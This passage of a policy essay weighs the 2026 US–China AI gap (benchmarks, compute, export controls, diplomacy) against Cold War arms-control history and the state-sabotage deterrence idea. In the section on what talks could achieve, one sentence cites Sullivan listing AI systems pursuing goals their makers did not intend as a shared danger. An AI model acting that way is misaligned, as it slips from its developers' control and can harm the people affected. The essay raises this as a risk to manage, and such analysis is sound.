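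China's position may have softened slightly in November 2026, when Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration contains no limits. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. His foreign ministry had called such talks unreasonable five weeks earlier, so he may have left it out just to be a polite host.

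Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building weapons if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. If he was right, and the cut came from the usable stockpile, the United States would keep about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China. Beijing would then be asking for a much smaller gap rather than parity. But this is Trump's account of a private conversation, and Chinese officials may have named a figure they expected him to reject.

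## How far is China behind the United States in AI?

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI vary widely. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said on a Brookings podcast in June 2026 that the lead was "Three months, six months, 18 months," depending on whom you ask. Analysts can estimate how many nuclear warheads China has, but before they can estimate the gap in AI, they have to decide what to measure.

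Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing that May, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that China was eight months behind the United States, and that in 2026 it would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms. The eight-month gap is between finished models, and the 2 per cent refers to the chips that companies need to build and run the next ones. Other evidence broadly supports both figures, but they don't explain how Chinese companies stay so close with so few chips.

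### The lag in months

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, also arrived at eight months. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They covered hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI then estimated an overall score for each model with a method first developed for human exams. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

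p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model has an even chance of solving the task. On the scale CAISI uses for its results, every extra 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

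Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies made every model that led the index from 2023 onwards. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and fourteen months. At the end of 2025 the best American model scored about 154 and the best Chinese ones about 145. Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point gap is equivalent to seven or eight months of progress.

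On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

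Kimi K3 did much worse on other tasks. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it scored about 39 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, where some American models scored close to 90. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested whether it could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

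The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If that score is right, China's lag in months was roughly steady up to the summer of 2026, though laboratories in both countries have released newer models since.

Some Chinese experts think the gap is smaller. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026) that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Epoch AI found no gap longer than 14 months after 2023, so he probably exaggerated how much China had caught up. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, considered Chinese models broadly comparable to US models in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool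 use, which fits Kimi K3's uneven results.

### Why the estimates disagree

Bloomberg Intelligence expresses the gap as a percentage. The gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the year before June 2026, then fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 per cent. But Stanford University's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March, as Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported. The Bloomberg series shows the gap narrowing, but neither source's percentages can be converted into months, and how much a few points mean depends on the test.

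CAISI's results show how much the choice of test matters:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |

The leading models now answer nearly every question on the mathematics and science tests correctly. A better model can't score much higher, so an average that includes many such tests makes the gap look small. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, on purpose or by accident, which is harder with a private test like PortBench. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, so its estimate of eight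 months is more credible.

Even that figure covers only models the public can use. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the rankings on which Kimi K3 did well left out Mythos, a more capable model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but Mythos shows that public rankings can understate the American lead.

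Some estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones instead of comparing countries. Many leading Chinese companies release their models as open weights. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the lag had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four. This is only a rough guide to China's position, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

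Edwards and Emberson's four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points on the Epoch index, but at the usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. Part of the difference may arise because progress is uneven. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that progress comes in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Comparing it with the American model that scores just below it makes the lag look longer, and comparing it with the one just above makes the lag look shorter. The blogger prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

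Chinese companies also train their models on the answers of more capable American models, a technique called distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this, although analysts did not think it was the only reason for their progress. A distilled model can do what its test scores suggest, but its developer may depend on the next American model to make the next advance. A small lag can therefore hide a larger difference in what the two countries could do alone.

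### Computing power

The gap in compute, the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models, is much larger. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100. This leaves out memory and software, which can make a chip much less useful than its peak speed suggests. The measure probably overstates the usefulness of Chinese chips. Yu complained that they often use different software systems and that developers lose time adapting models to each one.

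By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That would be nearly 11 million H100-equivalents.

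China had perhaps 2 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000, roughly a third of China's total, which implies the 2 million figure. The smuggled amount could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total is uncertain too. A discrepancy in trade records gives some idea of the scale of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

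Another approach is to estimate China's computing power from how much AI it uses. In ChinaTalk's follow-up article, which tried this, changing the assumed share of Chinese chips in use at any moment by one percentage point changed the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. The plausible range for that share was 10 to 30 per cent, so this method is also inconclusive.

On these figures, China owned about a fifth as much compute as the five American companies. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that in 2026 China would own less than 5 per cent as much as the United States. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because American companies were adding chips quickly that year and the projection may not count smuggled chips.

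The gap in installed compute is widening. The American company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about as much compute as all of China owned at the start of the year. Epoch also estimated that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

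McGuire's 2 per cent refers to yearly output, and combines the number of chips with their quality. For example, if Chinese firms made one chip for every ten American ones, and each Chinese chip did a fifth of the work, China would produce 2 per cent as much computing power. The figure covers a single year, so it does not show whether the gap in output is growing. Imports matter so much partly because China owns a larger share of the world's compute than it could have made for itself. If it lost access to foreign chips, that share would gradually fall towards its share of production.

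So far Chinese companies have needed far less compute to stay close. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored only five points lower on the index. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but even half that ratio would be a large difference. Chinese engineers may use compute more efficiently. Following also takes less compute than leading, especially when the follower can train on the outputs of the leader's models.

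### Money and use

American companies can buy so many chips because they have far more money. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites a broader estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, and calls the American advantage in capital "overwhelming". Comparisons of private investment understate China's strength, because the state funds part of its AI industry. Still, Kyle Chan of Brookings cited forecasts that American technology companies would spend at least a trillion dollars on data centres and other computing infrastructure in 2027, so the dollar gap is probably widening.

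China does best on how much its models are used. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to 7 October 2026, processing about 85 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models take in and produce). Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion. Chinese companies are ahead on this measure, but OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or another company's own service directly. Edelman said some American companies were uneasy about Chinese open models but used them anyway because they cost about 5 per cent as much.

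### What export controls do to the gap

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023. That gap doesn't show how much the controls have achieved, because nobody knows how close China would be without them. Chan thinks the controls are slowing Chinese laboratories in the short term while giving Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

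The controls also had a large gap. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. King estimated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's compute by more than 60 per cent.

On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, wants to stop companies using "remote computing arrangements" to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

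The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that operate together count as one. The licence requirement also applies to chips already abroad if their owner starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The government also extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling.

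Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power for training and prefers overseas providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). It usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it expected to need a year or more per model if it lost its overseas access entirely (The Business Times, 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, American models would advance about seven points in those extra six months, nearly as much as the whole gap at the end of 2025.

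Z.ai was already late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A source blamed the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

These accounts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's estimate describes the worst case. BIS could grant licences, and the rule would affect companies that own more chips in China less. DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Huawei's chips. In late November Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. McGuire thought much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, but he was arguing for those controls, and nobody has yet measured the effect of the new rule.

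### Which measure would a negotiator care about?

A negotiator would want to know what each country could build next, and installed compute is a better guide to that than the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones. Similarly, the throw-weight of Soviet missiles (the payload they could carry) was a better guide than the current number of warheads to how many the Soviet Union might have later. Installed compute also changes more slowly than model rankings, which a single new model can overturn, but rented and smuggled chips make China's total hard to establish.

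Where those chips come from also matters. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation and other means. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, it would slow too once there was nothing newer to copy, but if it is mostly homegrown, China would soon catch up.

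For a narrower agreement on hacking, the relevant figures would be those from the British and American cyber tests, where China was much further behind than in the general rankings. But Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model.

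## Does the AI gap block negotiated limits?

The gap has not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI. Since 2024 they have held official talks, declared that humans should control nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these steps limits chips, training or models. On the public record, neither government has asked the other to accept such a limit. In 1964, by contrast, the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, which the Soviet Union rejected.

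### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first session devoted to the risks of AI. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser when they met, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the session produced no significant results, but thinks it identified risks that needed more work. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, is more critical. He writes in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that Washington sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared dangers, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

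That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Sullivan, the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so China had to be willing to differ from Russia publicly. A limit on something both countries want will probably take much longer, since this promise required neither country to give anything up.

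Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments were reportedly considering a regular dialogue on AI safety. They announced one in September, when Xi visited Washington. American and Chinese teams had discussed AI alongside trade a few days earlier, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", hold another round no later than November and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement called it AI.

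Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the AI safety channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

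It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session. In any case, the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted.

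By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced a broader understanding about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said it covered "any military decisions" the technology makes, then "major military actions", and later the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own targets would violate the first version but might comply with the last if a person had ordered the operation. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026), reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions.

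McGuire had predicted in the spring that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding contradicts that prediction only if it is read as broadly as possible.

### Who is refusing?

In 1964 the United States was ahead and offered a limit, which the Soviet Union refused. In 2026 the public positions of the United States and China were closer to the reverse. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed anything "to control and stifle SI", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges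 risks* (2026).

But Xi has not offered a limit either. Hardly any government objects to human control in principle. Xi also told the same audience in Shenzhen that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth". After the September summit, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

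Chinese military writers are more openly suspicious. McGuire reports that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and argue that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire is arguing against trusting Beijing, so he had reason to choose the harshest examples. Still, the strategists' view fits the foreign ministry's complaint that it is unfair to ask China to join nuclear talks at this stage.

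A country that is behind can call for restraint in general while rejecting any specific limit. The Soviet Union did this in the 1960s, when it campaigned for general disarmament but turned down the freeze.

The American position has changed more. In 1964 a freeze would have preserved a lead of nearly four to one in missiles and bombers, and Washington was already thinking of slowing production. Trump expects the United States to do better by continuing to race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If the gap is blocking limits now, it may be mainly by making the United States, as the leader, unwilling to accept them.

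### Should talks on control wait for parity?

China Books Review's *Before parity* takes the Soviet Union as its model for China and concludes that serious talks on control must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, prompted the essay. For the time being it proposes five smaller steps:

- The United States would restate its objection to Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure and its own commitment not to make them.
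- When a new model crossed a defined threshold above the state of the art, there would be a pause for defenders to catch up.
- Beijing would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook America's.
- Washington would make deeper engagement depend on changes in China's behaviour in cyberspace.
- Both would declare an interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from non-state groups.

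In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to test the software of selected Chinese companies for flaws.

The pause is more ambitious than the essay's argument about parity would suggest. It would hold back the leader's best models while placing no limits on the laggard until it moved ahead. Beijing would have little reason to refuse these terms, even without parity.

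Moscow's refusal in 1964 supports the essay's main claim, but the next few years support it less well. Moscow agreed to talks in 1968, when it was still behind in ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers, though it waited to sign limits until it was ahead in ICBMs. Japan, however, signed the Washington Naval Treaty at three-fifths of American strength.

Waiting for "comparable" capabilities could also mean that serious talks never begin. The Soviet Union could draw level in ICBMs because the United States had stopped at 1,054, but American AI companies have not stopped improving their models. According to the essay, Anthropic's founder expected Chinese developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. By then, American companies would probably have something better, so China could match each American model in turn without ever matching the newest one.

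### Should the gap widen first?

McGuire starts from a similar view of China but gives the opposite advice. He sees three ways to get China to bargain seriously. The United States could loosen export controls and let China catch up, tighten them and extend its lead, or wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He prefers tightening them. He argues that no effective agreement is possible as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisals for cheating. If China saw a wide and growing gap and felt threatened by American AI, it might accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States.

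The history of 1964 weakens the case for this plan. The United States had about four ICBMs for every Soviet one when Johnson proposed the freeze, and Moscow responded by refusing it and increasing its ICBM force nearly sixfold in five years. McGuire credits the missile crisis of October 1962 with making the hotline and the test ban possible, but the crisis did not persuade Moscow to limit its missiles when Johnson proposed the freeze only fifteen months later.

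His best reply is that the Soviet Union could catch up and China might not be able to. The Soviet Union built its own missiles, so Washington could not hold it back by restricting exports. Chinese AI companies still rely heavily on American chips, which Washington can restrict. On this reading, 1964 shows that a wide gap is not enough to make the laggard accept limits, because the laggard must also expect the gap to last. This is the trajectory version of the parity thesis, and Japan's decision in 1922 supports it.

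So far, though, China does not seem to have given up on closing the gap, and McGuire himself says that Beijing believes it can. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought China was "probably many years behind", but its response looks more like the Soviet build-up than Japan's acceptance of second place.

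McGuire's best case is an American lead of eighteen to twenty-four months. He calls that an eternity in AI development, but Beijing may not think it has lost if it expects to match today's American models in two years. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that export controls only postpone powerful Chinese AI, because Washington cannot keep computing power from China forever. They add that a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance much less than tenfold, which limits what a richer leader can gain by spending more.

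Two other things could go wrong with McGuire's plan. First, Japan received substantial concessions for accepting an inferior fleet, including American promises to scrap ships and not to build new Pacific bases. If China has as little leverage as McGuire expects, Washington would have little reason to offer it anything. Second, McGuire expects better American models to help detect cheating, which might make China more likely to comply. But weaker states have more to fear from inspectors, as Iraq did, so a wider gap could make China more willing to sign but less willing to be inspected.

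China might also turn to sabotage or force before it gave up. China Books Review's essay warns that China's incentive for sabotage grows as it sees itself falling further behind. Brundage and Werner think that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or attack weak points in the chip supply chain. Likewise, in Fearon's model of war, a state that expects its position to worsen sharply may prefer to fight early.

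### Are limits a mistake whoever is ahead?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject negotiated limits altogether. They argue that AI is not a type of weapon that governments can count and cap. Someone could use one model for legal work, email scams and protein design on the same day, and an inspector would see no change. They think computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity are all unsuitable for inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the paper that makes this argument.)

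They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold the United States to its promises. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. The Soviet record is the better precedent for a negotiated limit, because the victors imposed Versailles. In 1989, for example, the Soviet government admitted that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty. But that treaty also helped keep both countries from building nationwide missile defences for thirty years, so a limit can be useful even if one side breaks part of it.

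Dodge and Hochberg believe that China wants arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1964, but it refused a freeze proposed by the United States. Inspections may explain the difference. The American freeze included them, and a country that was behind and planned to cheat would want a limit nobody could check. Offering China AI limits with serious inspections would therefore be a good test of its intentions.

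They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can verify limits on AI. A government that could track chips well enough to keep them out of China would have made a good start on counting them for a treaty, and the smuggling they describe would undermine both the export controls and the count. They could answer that export controls need only allied cooperation, while a treaty limit would require China to reveal the chips it makes itself.

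The paper cites estimates that these Western advantages have a half-life of five to ten years. If so, American negotiators could get more for relaxing the controls now than in the 2030s. The officials who prepared for SALT made the same point when they called the American MIRV programme a wasting asset. Dodge and Hochberg would not be persuaded, since they don't think any bargain with Beijing is worth having. But for anyone less certain that China would cheat, the estimates are a reason to negotiate early.

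### What could talks achieve now?

The case for talking despite the gap rests on dangers that do not depend on who is ahead. Sullivan lists terrorists using AI to design biological weapons or disable infrastructure, military systems starting a war by accident, and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. He does not want the United States to give up its lead, which he worked to preserve in government. Brundage and Werner want Washington to act before Beijing fully mobilises its industry behind AI, and to reassure Chinese leaders that the United States does not intend to use AI to undermine their rule.

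Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

The early 1960s suggest that both Sullivan and Kreps are right. A large American lead did not prevent the hotline or the test ban in 1963, but the proposed freeze failed the next year. The US–China record on AI so far resembles the hotline much more than the freeze.

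Talks can also prepare the way for later limits. Moscow signed the ABM Treaty eight years after Foster, the American arms control chief, suggested giving up large missile defences. That is a good reason to start talks early, although eight years is a very long time in AI.

McGuire worries that Beijing will use the dialogue to seek technology, so he would keep export controls off the agenda. This might keep the discussion on safety, but it would also remove the subject China cares about most. If China, as the country that is behind, has nothing to gain from the talks, it has little reason to send its best people.

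### How AI differs from missiles

All these positions draw partly on the nuclear record, which may be a poor guide to AI. An AI model, unlike a missile, can help engineers develop its successor. The US lead in capability could therefore grow even if China stayed the same number of months behind.

The gap in capability is roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the lag. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, an eight-month lag is a gap of about 9 points. If AI tools doubled the speed of progress in both countries, the same lag would be a gap of about 19 points. If they sped up only American research, the lag would grow as well.

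Nobody knows whether one country will gain a runaway lead in AI. Sullivan notes that some experts expect an explosion of machine intelligence within a few years, while others think AI is a "normal" technology that will take decades to adopt fully. China's lag has stayed fairly steady since 2023, which is some evidence against a runaway lead so far.

Soviet leaders in 1964 could expect to be in a stronger position in five years if they refused a limit. Chinese leaders would face a different choice if they expected the American lead in AI to compound. They would have reason to want a limit soon, while the gap was still small, but an American government with the same expectation would have reason to refuse one.

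Commercial interests also make the leading country less willing to accept limits. A missile freeze would have done little harm to the US economy. A limit on AI could reduce the revenue of some of the largest American companies, and it would slow China's growth too. Private companies control the pace of American AI development more than contractors ever controlled the pace of missile development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman scaled back his company's development, according to ABC News. Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Without some assurance about China, companies may not maintain such slowdowns for long.

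The most important difference may be that no level of AI capability is obviously enough. Nixon could accept "sufficiency" in missiles partly because extra ones added little. But a better AI model might bring new weapons, scientific discoveries or profits, however good the previous one was.

This weakens the case for waiting until China catches up. Parity in missiles helped produce limits partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both already had enough. If neither the United States nor China thinks it has enough AI, parity could make the race more intense, since either might hope to win with one more advance. Improving some narrower capabilities may still eventually bring little benefit. Once both countries can shut down each other's power grids, for example, a better way of doing so may not be worth much, at least until defences improve.

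### Could the threat of sabotage replace parity?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a different source of restraint, the threat of sabotage. They argued that no great power would let a rival get close to building AI far more capable than humans, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it and harm everyone. Other states would therefore try to sabotage the project. They could hack a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

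Every government would know this, so each should hesitate to bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggested building data centres away from cities and clarifying which actions would provoke which responses.

The idea matters here because it does not require equal models. Just as a small second-strike force can deter a much stronger rival, China might be able to wreck an American AI project even if it were well behind. The United States would then have a reason to bargain before China caught up.

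However, nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an obvious attack, while sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeded, based on a guess about its progress. A large training run for a commercial model might look like a bid for dominance, and an important software advance might not be visible. Each government would be tempted to sabotage its rival early in case it had already missed the signs.

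Sabotage might also achieve too little. Engineers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, and a company can spread its work across several sites, so cyberattacks might cause only a short delay. China's models were well behind the best American ones at hacking in the British and American tests. Missiles would do more lasting damage, but a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas would risk nuclear war, so Washington might not believe the threat.

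Supporters can reply that the threat of sabotage can deter even if sabotage is not certain to succeed, because even a moderate chance of losing an enormous investment might make a government or company more cautious. They can also say that the incentive to attack exists whether or not anyone adopts the doctrine, so governments should try to manage it. Inspections would help by showing each side that the other was not close to a breakthrough, but the two governments would have to negotiate them while one was still ahead.

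## Can China's energy, factories and talent offset American chips?

China could bargain with more than sabotage while its models were still behind. JPMorganChase lists China's energy infrastructure, its engineers and its hold on parts of the hardware supply chain among the things that make it a formidable competitor, despite the American lead in chips. But people who say that such strengths "offset" the American lead can mean different things.

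A Chinese strength can be a substitute if it helps China make equally good AI with fewer or worse chips. It can be leverage if China can get something it wants, such as chips, by threatening to withhold it. It can also be a balancing advantage, which both governments accept as making up for the other side's lead when they sign an agreement. In SALT I, American bombers helped make up for extra Soviet missiles in this way. A strength may work in one of these ways but not the others. Rare earths, for example, are good leverage, but having more of them would not help China train a better model.

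### What each country has

The electricity figures below come from Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*, the robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics, and the manufacturing figures from the United Nations. The figures on researchers come from MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied authors whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

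| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand, 2025 | 10,573 TWh | 4,536 TWh |
| Increase in demand during 2025 | 503 TWh | 131 TWh |
| Increase in solar generation during 2025 | 336 TWh | 85 TWh |
| New wind capacity, 2025 | 119 GW | 5.6 GW |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 295,000 | 34,200 |
| Share of world manufacturing output, 2023 | nearly 30% | about 17% |
| Leading AI researchers who took their first degree there | 47% | 18% |
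| Leading AI researchers who worked there | 28% | 42% |

China's total generating capacity grew by 16 per cent in 2025 to 3.89 terawatts (pv magazine India, *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025*, 2026), an increase of about 540 gigawatts. That figure overstates the gain in usable power, because most of the new capacity was wind and solar, which are often idle. China's State Council (2026) reported that wind and solar made up 47 per cent of the country's capacity but only 22 per cent of its output.

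American power projects can wait years for a grid connection. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant finished in 2023 had applied for its connection about five years earlier. Edelman, the former White House technology official, told Brookings that China had more spare capacity in its grid and that American companies had announced far more data centres than they were on course to finish.

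So far, though, the richest American companies have found ways around the queue. SpaceX's AI company began clearing land for Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, in February 2025, and installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to power it quickly. By June 2026 the site had computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Huawei broke ground on its Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia in October 2023 and had reached 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Despite America's slower grid, SpaceX's AI company built nearly fourteen times as much computing capacity in less than half the time.

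It is harder to say which side the talent figures favor. Nearly half of the leading researchers had studied in China, but many of them then went to work for American companies and universities. The count is also four years old, and the distribution of talent can change much faster than power capacity. A change in American visa rules or good offers from Chinese laboratories could shift the balance within months.

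### Electricity in place of better chips

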